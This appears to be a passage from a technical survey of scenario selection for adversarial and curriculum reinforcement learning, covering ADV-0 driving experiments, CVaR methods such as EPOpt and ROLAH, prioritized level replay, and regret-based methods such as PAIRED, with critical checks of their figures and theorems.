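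With five of the six algorithms, softmax selection reduced the crash rate by 2.4 to 3.7 percentage points compared with CAT. With TD3, it increased the rate from 28.1 to 31.4 per cent, and its five runs varied far more than CAT's. In the original CAT experiments, CAT reduced crashes on recorded traffic from 20 to 13 per cent, but in this study it reduced them only from 20.9 to 18.3 per cent. CAT may therefore be a weaker baseline here than it was in the original experiments.

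The effect of retraining is easier to assess because the selection rule and the score stay the same. Retraining lowered the crash rate by another 1.8 points on average and raised the return by 3.4. More than half of the reduction in crashes came from TD3, where the rate fell by 5.9 points. The average reduction for the other five algorithms was about 1 point, and for one of them, GRPO, it was only 0.2. Retraining also made the drivers more resistant to stronger attacks. When a retrained traffic model replaced the original as the source of attacks, the return fell by 4.9 per cent for drivers trained without retraining and by 2.5 per cent for drivers trained with it.

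These tests measure how the drivers perform against several fixed ways of generating attacks. They don't measure the worst case, because none of them trains an adversary from scratch against a fully trained driver.

### The temperature test

Only the temperature test varies how strongly selection favours severe scenarios without also changing the score. Nie and colleagues found that drivers did best at a temperature of 0.1 and worse both near zero and at 5.0, where they liken the method to domain randomisation. They suggest that the attacker overwhelms the driver early in training at very low temperatures and no longer finds weaknesses reliably at high ones.

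This looks like direct evidence for balancing severity and variety, but how to interpret it depends on the scale of the returns, and the paper doesn't mention rescaling them before the softmax. The code is not public, so outsiders can't check whether they were rescaled. The 5-point margin in the retraining step makes sense only for unscaled returns.

With unscaled returns, a temperature of 0.1 would make selection almost hard. Suppose the five stored drives all go at 10 metres per second. If one opponent path hits one of them a tenth of a second sooner than another path does, its estimated return is 0.2 points lower, which makes it 7.4 times as likely to be chosen. The random draw would mostly choose between near-copies of the same collision.

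A temperature of 5.0 would then be far from domain randomisation. Suppose one candidate in a pool had a return of 29.9 and the other 31 had returns of 43.2, the averages for the lowest-estimate and random attacks in the estimator tests. A temperature of 5.0 would select the severe candidate about 32 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent under uniform sampling. The description of the three temperatures fits much better if the program shrinks the returns to a range of about 0 to 1 before the softmax, as in the five-scenario example of the previous section. The program may do this even though the step is not described in the paper.

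If the returns are unscaled, ties might instead explain the difference between 0.1 and near zero. When no candidate touches any of the stored drives, all 32 usually have the same estimate. Softmax then picks among them at random, while a program that takes the minimum may return the first in the list every time. The gain would then come from breaking ties at random, which a designer could add to hard selection.

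The suggestion that severe attacks overwhelm the driver has some indirect support. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026), a study with several of the same researchers, argues that generators built to maximise collisions often produce scenes in which no reasonable driving could avoid a crash. About 4 per cent of the original generator's scenes were unsolvable in this way. Training on solvable scenes lowered the crash rate from 16.0 to 14.8 per cent in normal traffic and from 35.8 to 33.3 per cent under attack. These differences are about as large as the spread between runs, so unsolvable scenes may explain part of the problem with low temperatures but probably not all of it.

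Hard selection did not make training break down in these experiments. Nie and colleagues extended five runs of each method to two million steps, and none diverged, even with CAT. The spread in crash rates between runs was 3.4 points for CAT, 2.2 for softmax selection and 2.8 with retraining. This is mild evidence that softmax selection makes the outcome more predictable, although CAT also scores its candidates differently.

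### Rare failures and mined real scenes

Retraining raised the share of rare movements in the traffic model's output. The researchers sorted paths into ten groups by curvature, speed and displacement, and counted the two sparsest groups as rare. The comparison is between two traffic models, so it doesn't show how much variety softmax selection preserves at different temperatures.

The attacks also became less probable under the original model as training went on, as expected if the generator was using rarer scenarios to target the driver's weaknesses. They remained fairly realistic. On a penalty for unnatural driving, random paths scored 9.8, paths with the lowest estimated return scored 11.4, and paths chosen for collisions alone scored 12.0.

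To test without generated attacks, Nie and colleagues searched the Waymo recordings for another 500 dangerous or unusual scenes. They looked for four things: less than 0.4 seconds to a collision, one road user crossing another's path within a second, very hard braking or jerky motion, and rare types of movement. The table gives results with surrounding cars that react to the driver.

| Training | Near misses | Time needing very hard braking | Smallest time to collision |
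|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 90% | 70% | 0.59 s |
| Hand-written rule | 74% | 49% | 0.86 s |
| CAT | 83% | 45% | 0.83 s |
| Full ADV-0 | 63% | 34% | 0.99 s |

The middle column is the share of time in which avoiding a crash would have required braking at more than 6 metres per second squared. Full ADV-0 was best on all three measures here. When the surrounding cars instead followed their recorded paths, the hand-written rule had a slightly longer minimum time to collision than full ADV-0, 1.60 seconds compared with 1.53.

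These scenes are the best evidence that the training helps with dangers that no adversary generated, but the measures leave out the crash rate. A near miss counts only if the episode ends without a collision, so a driver could in principle lower its near-miss rate by crashing. That is unlikely here, because braking and time to collision improved. More importantly, the comparison omits softmax selection without retraining, so it can't show which part of ADV-0 made the difference.

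### Other planners and computing cost

ADV-0 also improved two existing motion planners, which plot a path a few seconds ahead for a separate controller to follow. Both had learned only by imitating recorded drivers. Further training with ADV-0 lowered the average crash rate from 35.7 to 26.3 per cent for PlanTF, which chooses among several candidate paths, and from 39.6 to 30.5 per cent for SMART, which builds its path piece by piece. There was no comparison with a planner that received the same reinforcement learning on ordinary traffic, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the adversary.

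On two NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics cards, a million training steps took 4.0 hours with CAT, 4.5 with softmax selection, and 5.9 with full ADV-0, which adds retraining. Memory use was 18.9, 20.7 and 23.4 gigabytes respectively. In the main comparison, every method trained for the same number of steps, but CAT could have trained for nearly 1.5 million steps in the time ADV-0 took for one million.

### The generalisation bound

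Besides the experiments, Nie and colleagues offer a theorem about real traffic:

J(π, real) ≥ J(π, adversarial) − [γ√2/(1 − γ)] × V_max × √KL

J(π, real) is the driver's expected return in real traffic, and J(π, adversarial) is its expected return under attack. V_max is the largest value a state can have, and KL is the average divergence of the retrained traffic model from the original.

The proof starts from a single time step. If two traffic models give different probabilities to the opponent's paths, the expected value of the next state differs by at most 2V_max times their total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Adding up the discounted differences over all later steps multiplies this by γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 at the experiments' discount factor of 0.99. Pinsker's inequality then replaces the distance with √(KL/2), giving a penalty of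 about

140 × V_max × √KL

Every return lies between −V_max and V_max, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee once the penalty reaches 2V_max, which happens at a KL divergence of only 0.0002. With a V_max of 60, about the return of a good run, the divergence would have to be below 0.00000035 to keep the penalty below 5 points. The paper defines V_max as the largest one-step reward divided by 0.01, which makes the penalty far larger. The reward for arriving is already 10 points, so V_max is at least 1,000.

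The paper reports a "KL drift" of 0.11 for CAT, 0.18 for softmax selection and 0.27 with retraining after two million steps, but doesn't define the term. It can't simply be the divergence in the theorem, which would be zero for CAT and softmax selection because they never change the traffic model. If the theorem's divergence were 0.27, the penalty would be about 73 times V_max. A companion theorem on safety violations has (1 − γ)² in the denominator, which makes its factor about 14,000 instead of 140.

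The theorem also does not account for selection. The driver trains on the path the softmax picks, and picking one path with certainty from 32 equally likely ones gives a KL divergence of log 32, or about 3.5, even if the traffic model never changes.

ADV-0 draws the opponent's path only once per episode, which allows a tighter bound: the expected return can differ by at most the range of possible returns times the total variation distance. With a range of 80 points and a divergence of 0.27, the bound is about 29 points, so a driver that earns 45 under attack would still be guaranteed about 16. At a divergence of 3.5, the bound is the full 80 points, so near-hard selection would remove the guarantee.

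Even a tight bound of this kind would not be a reason to prefer adversarial training. The proof assumes that the original traffic model matches real traffic, and has no term for the distance between them. If they do match, the penalty disappears when the adversary does nothing, and training on ordinary samples from the model maximises the real return directly. Nie and colleagues also apply the theorem to rare real events, as long as they are plausible under the traffic model. But the proof does not cover real traffic in which those events are more common than the model predicts, because that is a different distribution.

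## Worst-few averages and rank-based replay

Softmax selection depends on how far apart the returns are, so a designer who rescales the reward also has to change the temperature. Rules that use only the order of the scores don't need this adjustment. Some weight the worst few scenarios equally and ignore the rest, while others give every scenario a probability based on its rank.

### Conditional value at risk

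The average return over the worst part of a distribution is its conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure long used in finance. To compute it, choose a fraction α and find the return v that the controller falls below with probability α. Then

CVaR_α = average of J over the cases in which J ≤ v

At α = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches zero it approaches the minimum. Like the temperature, α moves the objective between domain randomisation and max-min. But α is a share of the scenarios, so its meaning doesn't depend on the units of the reward.

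In the motorway example, wet cut-ins make up 1 per cent of the draws. At α = 0.1, the bold driver's worst tenth is therefore 10 per cent cut-ins and 90 per cent ordinary driving, and its CVaR is 0.1 × (−44) + 0.9 × 60 = 49.6. The cautious driver's CVaR is 53.1. The cautious driver has the higher CVaR whenever α is below about 0.158, where cut-ins make up 6.3 per cent of the worst cases.

CVaR can also describe an adversary with limited freedom. Let p be the prior, and let the adversary choose any distribution q that satisfies

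q_k ≤ p_k/α for every scenario k

To minimize the average return, the adversary raises the probability of the worst scenario to its limit, then that of the next worst, until the probabilities add up to one. The result is the average return over the worst fraction α of scenarios under the prior. The softmax adversary's penalty grows as it departs from the prior, whereas this adversary has a fixed cap. At α = 0.1, it can make no scenario more than ten times as likely as it is under the prior.

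Pinto and colleagues argued that a stronger adversary in RARL makes training optimise lower percentiles of the return, but they gave no formula connecting the adversary's force to α. *ACReL* (2021) derives such a connection for an adversary with a budget for the whole episode. This budget also prevents the adversary from applying the worst possible disturbance at every step, which a separate limit on each step would allow.

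### EPOpt: training on the worst tenth

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) applied CVaR to simulated robots. For Hopper, the prior covers torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia.

1. Draw 240 combinations of these quantities from the prior.
2. Run the controller for one episode in each.
3. Find the return that marks the worst fraction α of the 240 episodes.
4. Update the controller using only the episodes at or below that return.

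With α = 0.1, the controller learns from about 24 of the 240 episodes in each round. The large batch is more likely to include rare scenarios. A scenario with a probability of 1 per cent is missing from 9 per cent of batches of 240, compared with 72.5 per cent of pools of 32.

The ranking is rough because each combination gets only one episode. The controller's actions and the starting conditions are both partly random during training. A robot may fall on easy ground by chance, so the worst 24 episodes may include some that provide little information about the physical settings.

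Rajeswaran and colleagues tested the trained controllers on a grid of physical settings. A return above 2,500 roughly means the robot hopped forward for the whole episode without falling.

| Episodes used in training | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One physical setting only | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |
| All episodes (α = 1) | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
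| Worst half | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| Worst fifth | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
| Worst tenth | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| Worst twentieth | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

All of the gain in the mean came from varying the physics, which nearly doubled it without any selection. Selecting the worst tenth then more than doubled the 10th percentile and lowered the mean by only 5 per cent, which is a good trade-off for a designer who cares about falls.

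The benefit does not grow steadily as α shrinks. Training on the worst half gave a lower 5th percentile than training on everything. Going from the worst tenth to the worst twentieth raised the 5th percentile by only 44 points and lowered the median by 347. At that setting, the controller learns from 12 episodes a round, so noisy updates may have contributed to this result as much as the harsher objective did. None of these figures comes from tests against a fresh adversary, so they measure performance across a range of fixed conditions, not in the worst case.

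The training also helped the controller handle, to some extent, differences it had not met in training. Rajeswaran and colleagues kept the torso mass at 6 during training and varied the other three quantities. The controller still worked over a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when the mass was varied too.

The worst tenth of scenarios is always drawn from the prior, so a bad prior directs training to the wrong scenarios. EPOpt can correct the prior with data from the target robot. After each trial, it gives more weight to the physical settings that best explain how the robot moved. In a test on a simulated target, EPOpt started with a prior far from the true settings. After five trials, it produced a controller that could hop without falling, while learning from scratch on the target would have taken more than 20,000 trials.

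### Learning only from failures

EPOpt does not use the worst tenth from the start. It trains on all episodes for the first 100 of its 200 rounds, because early selection made learning unstable. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, explain the difficulty using the standard estimate of the CVaR gradient. For a batch of N episodes with returns R_i, it is

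(1/αN) × sum over the worst αN episodes of (R_i − v) × g_i

where g_i is the direction that makes the actions in episode i more likely. Every R_i in the sum is at or below v, so the factor R_i − v is never positive. The update can therefore make actions from bad episodes less likely, but it never makes actions from good episodes more likely. If the controller finds an excellent way to cross difficult ground, that episode leaves the worst tenth and training ignores it. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this "blindness to success".

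Subtracting v is essential because changes to the controller also move episodes into and out of the worst tenth, and the term in v accounts for that movement. In ordinary training, subtracting a constant from every return reduces noise without changing the average update. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014) derived a gradient formula that can be estimated from samples. EPOpt replaces v with a prediction of the return fitted to the selected episodes. When Rajeswaran and colleagues left out any such correction, the controller deteriorated quickly after the switch to the worst tenth.

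The gradient can also vanish, as Luo and Delage point out. If all the selected episodes have the same return, every R_i equals v and the sum is zero. This is a milder form of the unavoidable-crash problem discussed under hard selection. Suppose 4 per cent of scenarios are unsolvable and all return −50. At α = 0.1, they fill 40 per cent of the selected episodes, and the policy learns nothing useful from them but can still learn from the other 60 per cent. At α = 0.04, they fill the whole selection and learning stops.

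Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* starts with α near 1 and lowers it gradually. It also shifts the simulator's draws towards risky conditions, so that more of each batch is useful. Luo and Delage object that this needs control over the environment's randomness, but a designer working in simulation usually has that.
- Return capping, which Luo and Delage describe among earlier methods, maximises the average of min(R, v), with v held fixed. A success counts as v and a failure as less, so the controller learns from every episode.
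- Luo and Delage's own method uses the fact that CVaR is the average of all the quantiles below α. A quantile has a recursive formula, like the one for ordinary values, that uses all the data. They mix the two kinds of update, and in tests with clearly risky choices this learned faster than the CVaR gradient alone.

### ROLAH: the worst three of ten adversaries

EPOpt's scenarios are fixed simulator settings. ROLAH, by Dong and colleagues, applies a similar average to learned adversaries. It keeps a herd of m adversaries, and the controller maximises its average return against the k that currently harm it most. The experiments use m = 10 and k = 3.

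1. Run the controller against all ten adversaries and estimate its return against each.
2. Train the three most damaging adversaries to lower the return further. Leave the other seven unchanged.
3. Estimate all ten returns again and pick the worst three afresh.
4. Update the controller on equal numbers of episodes against those three.

RAP, which picks its adversaries uniformly, corresponds to k = m, and training on the single worst adversary corresponds to k = 1. Dong and colleagues chose a value in between because a single adversary may get stuck on a weak attack, and the worst possible attack might never happen in reality. Averaging over three adversaries should reduce the influence of one unrealistic attack.

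Averaging over the worst three adversaries makes the objective milder than the worst case only as long as the adversaries remain different, and the method doesn't reward them for staying different. Every adversary in the herd learns, and the most harmful herd would contain three near-copies of the single worst attack. The average of the worst three would then nearly equal the worst case.

The table shows the normalised returns against fresh adversaries, with two learning algorithms, TRPO and PPO.

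| Robot and algorithm | One adversary | Ten, chosen uniformly | ROLAH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TRPO | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Half-Cheetah, TRPO | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Walker2d, TRPO | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Hopper, PPO | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Half-Cheetah, PPO | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

ROLAH beat uniform choice in all six rows, although its scores often varied widely, such as 0.51 ± 0.43 on Half-Cheetah with PPO. It beat a single adversary by a large margin in five rows but had no advantage on Hopper with PPO. With TRPO, ROLAH also kept its performance when there was no disturbance, scoring 0.95 on Hopper, compared with 0.84 for uniform choice and 0.78 for a controller trained without an adversary.

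A further experiment on Hopper suggests that the choice of which adversaries to train matters more than the choice of which to practise against. When Dong and colleagues trained all ten adversaries in every round, the score against fresh adversaries fell from 0.84 to 0.63, slightly below the 0.70 for uniform choice. In this test, averaging over the worst three helped only when the other seven adversaries stayed unchanged. Leaving them unchanged may preserve variety, because an attack that the controller has learned to handle remains in the herd and returns to training if the controller becomes vulnerable to it again. Dong and colleagues did not test this explanation.

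### How many adversaries are enough?

Dong and colleagues support the use of a herd with a covering argument. It measures the distance between two adversaries, a and b, by the largest difference they make to any controller:

d(a, b) = max over π of |J(π, a) − J(π, b)|

Start with one adversary and keep adding others, as long as each new one is more than ε from all those already in the set. When no more will fit, every possible adversary must lie within ε of some member, or it could have joined the set. Now take any controller π, and let a* be the adversary that does it the most harm. Some member a is within ε of a*, so

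lowest return in the set ≤ J(π, a) ≤ J(π, a*) + ε

The worst member of the set is therefore almost as harmful as the worst adversary overall. Testing each member is enough to find a nearly worst case, without training an adversary.

The set of adversaries may have to be very large. Dong and colleagues suggest that about r/ε adversaries are needed, where r is the greatest distance between any two. But their theorem gives this number as a minimum, so it doesn't show that a small set is enough. Suppose each adversary has ten settings, each with a value between 0 and 1, and for each setting there is a controller whose return equals that value. The distance between two adversaries is then the largest difference between their values for any one setting. With ε = 0.1, r/ε is 10, but a set built this way would have at least 5¹⁰ members, or nearly ten million.

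A second theorem covers adversaries drawn at random. If each draw has a probability h of landing close enough to the worst adversary, all m draws miss with probability (1 − h)^m. With h = 0.05, it takes 59 draws to have a 95 per cent chance that at least one lands close enough, and ten draws give only a 40 per cent chance. For a neural network with thousands of parameters, h could be far smaller.

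Neither theorem covers the herd used in the experiments, because its adversaries learn, so the case for ROLAH rests on its test results. Dong and colleagues turned to learning because, as they acknowledge, even checking the distance between two adversaries is hard in practice.

### Worst-case distributions of adversaries

In *Variational Adversarial Training Towards Policies with Improved Robustness* (2025), Dong, Hsu and colleagues replace their earlier herd with a probability distribution over adversaries. They separate two errors in ordinary adversarial training, which is too optimistic when the adversary fails to find the worst attack and too pessimistic when the allowed attacks include implausible ones. They observe that these errors do not cancel out. For example, an adversary could settle on an implausible attack that does little harm and miss a realistic one that does more.

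One method searches for the most harmful distribution of adversaries instead of a single most harmful adversary, and trains the controller to raise a low quantile of its return under that distribution. It is reportedly more robust than existing methods, and a simplified version that needs less computation reportedly does only slightly worse.

The 10 per cent quantile marks where the worst tenth of returns begins, but unlike CVaR, it doesn't depend on how bad the returns within that tenth are. If the worst 5 per cent of returns fell from 5 to −50, the quantile would stay the same, while the CVaR at α = 0.1 would fall by 27.5. Ignoring these extremes is useful if they come from implausible attacks, but dangerous if they are real crashes.

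### Prioritized Level Replay

EPOpt and ROLAH score every candidate in every round, which uses many episodes that never train the controller. A cheaper approach is to remember the score from the last time the controller played a scenario. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2021), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, did this for computer games whose levels come from a random generator. Their method, PLR, sometimes plays a new level and sometimes replays an old one. To choose an old one, it sorts the levels by score, gives the highest score rank 1, and computes

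P_score(i) ∝ (1/rank_i)^(1/β)

The parameter β works like a temperature. At β = 1, the top level is twice as likely to be chosen as the second and three times as likely as the third. As β approaches zero, the probability of choosing the top level approaches one, and as β grows, the choice approaches uniform.

This score is not severity. PLR uses value error, which measures how wrong the program's learned value function V was about the return. At each time step, the surprise is

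δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

where r_t is the reward, s_t is the state and γ is the discount factor. PLR adds up the surprises from each step onwards, giving later ones less weight, and averages the absolute values of these sums over the episode. A level that always ends in the same crash has high severity, but its value error becomes small once V has learned to predict the crash. A designer could apply the same ranking formula to severity, with quite different results.

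### Why old scores need refreshing

A level's stored score describes the controller as it was when it last played that level. After thousands of updates, the controller may have mastered a level whose stored score is high, or forgotten how to play one whose stored score is low. The program soon replays the high-scoring level and corrects its score, but a low score can stay wrong indefinitely because the program rarely replays that level.

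PLR therefore reserves a share ρ of its replays for levels it has not visited recently:

P(i) = (1 − ρ) × P_score(i) + ρ × P_stale(i)

P_stale(i) ∝ c − c_i

Here c is the number of episodes so far, c_i is the episode in which level i last appeared, and c − c_i is the level's staleness.

With 400 driving scenes and ρ = 0.1, this rule would select a scene that never ranked near the top about once every 4,000 episodes, compared with once every 400 under uniform sampling. About 4 per cent of the gaps between selections would exceed 8,000 episodes, compared with about 14 per cent if the share reserved for staleness went to uniform draws instead.

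### Results in games and in driving

Jiang and colleagues tested PLR on Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. The controllers trained on 200 levels of each game and then played new levels. With returns scaled so that uniform sampling scored 100, PLR averaged 128. The improvement was statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games. In BigFish, the average return rose from 3.7 to 10.9, while in Maze it stayed at 5.5. Combining PLR with a method that alters the game's images raised the overall score to 176.

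Prioritized Level Replay chose β and ρ partly by looking at test returns in these same games, which may inflate the result. But it kept those settings for a harder version of the benchmark, where PLR still improved the average return by 35 per cent.

PLR improved on uniform sampling only when it used both parts of the formula, score and staleness. Ranking by score alone did considerably worse than uniform sampling. Staleness alone also did worse, which is surprising because it visits the levels more evenly than uniform sampling does.

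The evidence on how sharply to favour the top level is less clear. Jiang and colleagues report that ranking tended to do better than greedy choice, which always takes the top-ranked level, and proportional choice, which picks levels with probability proportional to their scores. But the best setting for ranking, β = 0.1, is almost greedy. It raises 1/rank to the tenth power, which gives the top level 99.9 per cent of the score-based probability, so most of the variety in replay came from the 10 per cent share for stale levels. Proportional choice gave significant gains in 11 games, one more than ranking, and about the same normalised average, but its unscaled returns were lower and it overfitted more to the training levels.

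*Avalon-M1* (2026) uses the same formula to choose training tasks, but with a much gentler setting, β = 1 and ρ = 0.05. Over 200 tasks, the top-ranked task would get about 17 per cent of the score-based probability. *Avalon-M1* also plays every new task once before replaying any.

PLR can also work with an unlimited supply of levels by storing only the most promising ones. In a maze game, smaller stores gave worse results on new levels, and a store of 500 levels did no better than uniform sampling. PLR can replay only the levels it has stored, so discarding levels limits the variety available for replay.

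These tests measure average play on new levels, so they give little evidence of resistance to an adversary. The same limit applies to the largest driving experiment with this rule. In *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026) trained a single controller to drive all the vehicles in recorded Waymo scenes. They combined ranking and staleness with several scores. With replay, the controller reached a 99 per cent success rate a billion time steps sooner than with uniform sampling, and training time fell by 77 per cent. Choosing the scenes took only about 1 per cent of the computing time. Replay also beat hand-designed orderings of the scenes, with one exception at the largest scale. The gain is in training speed, because uniform sampling spends many episodes on scenes that the controller already handles or cannot yet learn from.

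### Heating and cooling a building

Jang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control*, applied replay to a controller that sets the heating and cooling temperatures of a simulated building. Its reward balances electricity use against occupants' comfort. Each scenario is a year of weather, described by average changes in temperature, humidity, wind speed, wind direction and sunshine. Training lasted three million simulated hours, or about 340 years.

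They compared four ways of choosing the weather:

- ordinary reinforcement learning in the recorded weather of Arizona
- domain randomisation, with all five quantities drawn uniformly from wide ranges
- a version of PLR that draws new weather from the same ranges but trains only on replayed weather
- ActivePLR, which searches for new weather in which the controller is uncertain, and replays it

ActivePLR measures uncertainty by switching off random parts of the value network several times and checking how much the network's predictions vary. It then adjusts the weather in the direction that increases this variation, with a penalty for moving too far from the Arizona recording.

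PLR beat domain randomisation in five kinds of extreme weather, including a drought, a humid heatwave and a cold snap. But the controller trained only on Arizona weather did better than both, and in Arizona's climate it was also 8 per cent better than either. Jang and colleagues suspect that the random weather was too unrealistic for the other two controllers to learn anything useful from it.

ActivePLR did best, improving on ordinary reinforcement learning by 9 per cent in Arizona weather and 3 per cent across all six test conditions, with 15 per cent fewer days of uncomfortable temperatures. But a version that generated weather in the same way and never replayed it did about as well, so most of the improvement in these tests came from proposing better weather scenarios rather than from the replay rule.

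Replay did help in one further test, in which Jang and colleagues moved the controllers to a more detailed version of the simulator, using it in place of a real building. The reward fell by 3.1 per cent with ActivePLR, 6.1 per cent without replay and 8.5 per cent with ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Five scenarios under each rule

The table compares the rules on the pool of five scenarios from the discussion of temperature. Their returns are 0.10 (A), 0.15 (B), 0.20 (C), 0.60 (D) and 0.90 (E), and A and B are the same kind of crash. The ranking rule uses severity as its score, and the last row is for the case where all five scenarios are equally stale.

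| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, τ = 0.1 | 50.5% | 30.6% | 18.6% | 0.3% | 0.02% | 2.8 |
| Worst two | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Worst three | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Ranking, β = 1 | 43.8% | 21.9% | 14.6% | 10.9% | 8.8% | 4.2 |
| Ranking, β = 0.1, with ρ = 0.1 | 91.9% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.5 |

Multiplying the reward by 100 would change only the softmax row, because the other rules use only the order of the returns. The drawback is that they weight a dangerous pool and a harmless one the same way. If the five returns were 0.900, 0.905, 0.910, 0.915 and 0.920, ranking with β = 1 would still give the scenario with the lowest return 43.8 per cent of the training, while softmax would give it 22 per cent, close to an even share.

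Order-based rules also limit the effect of an outlier. Suppose a fault in the simulator gives E a return of −50. Softmax would then train on E alone until the score changed. Ranking with β = 1 would give E 43.8 per cent of the training, and the worst-three rule would give it a third. The same limits apply when the −50 is a real failure that deserves more training.

In the wind example, such a limit can stabilise training. With an even prior, a CVaR adversary can give the worse wind a probability of at most 0.5/α. If α is at least 0.83, this never exceeds 60 per cent, so careful walking is the robot's best response however wrong the scores are. But at an α of 0.83 the adversary barely favours the worse wind, as was also the case with a temperature above 25. Ranking with β = 1 gives the worse wind a probability of 67 per cent, which is enough to keep the robot switching between leaning north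 and leaning south.

Ranking treats tied scenarios unequally, whereas softmax gives them equal probabilities. If two scenarios tie for the top score, the one ranked first is twice as likely to be selected as the other when β = 1, and 1,024 times as likely when β = 0.1. The program should therefore break ties at random in every round or give tied scenarios the same rank. This matters with a score like ADV-0's estimate, which is often identical for many candidates. EPOpt selects everything at or below a threshold, which treats ties equally but may select more episodes than intended.

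None of these rules accounts for similarity between scenarios. The worst-two rule trains only on one kind of crash. If the adversary added three more versions of A, the worst-three rule would also train only on that kind and would drop C. Under ranking with β = 1, C's share would fall from 14.6 to 6.1 per cent.

The rules also differ in whether a mild scenario keeps any chance of selection. A worst-few rule gives it none. This works for EPOpt and ROLAH because they score every candidate again in the next round, so an adversary that becomes dangerous again will return to training. PLR updates a level's score only when the controller plays it, so a level with no chance of selection would keep its old score permanently. Ranking with β = 1 gives even the mildest of 32 scenarios a 0.8 per cent chance. With β = 0.1, that chance is effectively zero, and only the staleness term brings the scenario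 back.

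## Selecting scenarios the controller can learn from

A scenario's severity doesn't measure whether any controller could do better. In an unsolvable scenario, such as one where a car swerves in half a metre ahead and stops dead, every action ends in a crash with the same return, so training has no better action to reinforce. Softmax selection still favours these scenarios because their returns are low.

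The problem grows as the controller improves. Suppose a pool of 32 motorway scenarios contains one unavoidable crash with a return of −50, one wet cut-in and 30 ordinary scenes. The bold driver gets a return of −44 in the cut-in, so at a temperature of 10 it trains on the unavoidable crash 65 per cent of the time and on the cut-in 35 per cent. Once it has learned to drive cautiously, it gets 45 in the cut-in and 54 in the ordinary scenes. Only the unavoidable crash still has a low return, so it takes up 99.9 per cent of the training.

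Mei and colleagues argue that unsolvable scenarios also make drivers too cautious. The value network may learn to predict a crash whenever another car comes close, and so train the driver to avoid harmless situations that look similar. Equal returns alone would not have this effect.

### Regret

One replacement for severity is regret, the gap between the best achievable return in a scenario and the controller's own:

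regret(π, s) = [max over π′ of J(π′, s)] − J(π, s)

An unavoidable crash has zero regret, because no controller scores better than −50. Regret also correctly ranks the late crash above the traffic jam, the two examples from the discussion of scoring. The car that crashes after 19 seconds earns 7 points, and the car stuck in the queue earns only 4. But avoiding the crash would have saved the first car about 50 points, while no driver could earn more than 4 in the queue.

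Regret can also replace return in the worst-case objective. If the allowed set contains an unavoidable crash, every controller has a worst return of −50, so the max-min objective ranks them all equally. The minimax-regret objective instead selects the controller whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose the best achievable returns are 60 on the empty road and 45 in the wet cut-in. The bold driver's largest regret is then 89, in the cut-in, and the cautious driver's is 6, on the empty road, so the objective selects the cautious driver.

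A scenario can have positive regret even when the controller has nothing left to learn from it. In the wind example, the best achievable return in either wind is 10, from leaning the right way. A robot that can't tell which wind is coming does best to walk carefully, for a return of 6, so its regret is 4 in both winds however long it trains. A program that selects scenarios by regret could keep choosing ones like these.

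### PAIRED and its guarantee

Nobody knows the best achievable return in most scenarios, so PAIRED, a method from 2020, estimates it with a second controller. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes how a teacher network designs scenarios while two controllers, the protagonist and the antagonist, train to raise their own returns in them. The teacher's reward is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. The teacher gets no reward for an unsolvable scenario, because both controllers fail.

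The theory concerns a teacher that maximises true regret. The controller trains to raise its return, which is the same as lowering its regret, since the best achievable return doesn't depend on what it does. Suppose the two reach an equilibrium, with controller π and scenario distribution q. For any other controller π′,

largest regret of π = average regret of π on q ≤ average regret of π′ on q ≤ largest regret of π′

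The equality holds because the teacher has put all the weight on the scenarios with the most regret. The next step holds because π does as well on q as any controller can, and the last because an average can't exceed the maximum. So no controller has a smaller worst-case regret than π. If one controller can solve every solvable scenario, and the difference in return between failing and succeeding is always larger than the difference between any two successes, π solves them all too.

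This guarantee applies only at an equilibrium, and Jiang and colleagues stress that nothing ensures training will reach one.

### Robust level replay

The same theory suggested a change to PLR, the method that replays stored game levels by rank and staleness. The original PLR also trains on each new random level as it arrives. If a share r of the training uses replayed levels, and replay always picks the levels with the most regret, Jiang and colleagues prove that at equilibrium the controller's worst-case regret exceeds the optimum by at most

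2 × (highest return − lowest return) × (1 − r)

If motorway returns range from −50 to 60 and half the training uses replayed scenarios (r = 0.5), this limit is 110 points. Regret can't exceed 110 points anyway, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this case. The limit falls to 11 points at r = 0.95 and to zero at r = 1.

The robust version of PLR therefore never trains on new levels. The controller plays each new level once, and the program scores the level and stores it if the score is high enough. Only replayed levels change the controller's parameters, so the data from first plays is used only for scoring. In practice, replay also draws some lower-ranked levels and some that have not been played recently, so it only approximates the teacher in the proof.

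Robust PLR needs a regret estimate without a second controller, and Jiang and colleagues tried two. One keeps only the positive part of PLR's value error, counting the times when the controller did better than its value function predicted. The other compares the prediction with the best return the controller has ever achieved on that level:

score = R_max − V(s₀)

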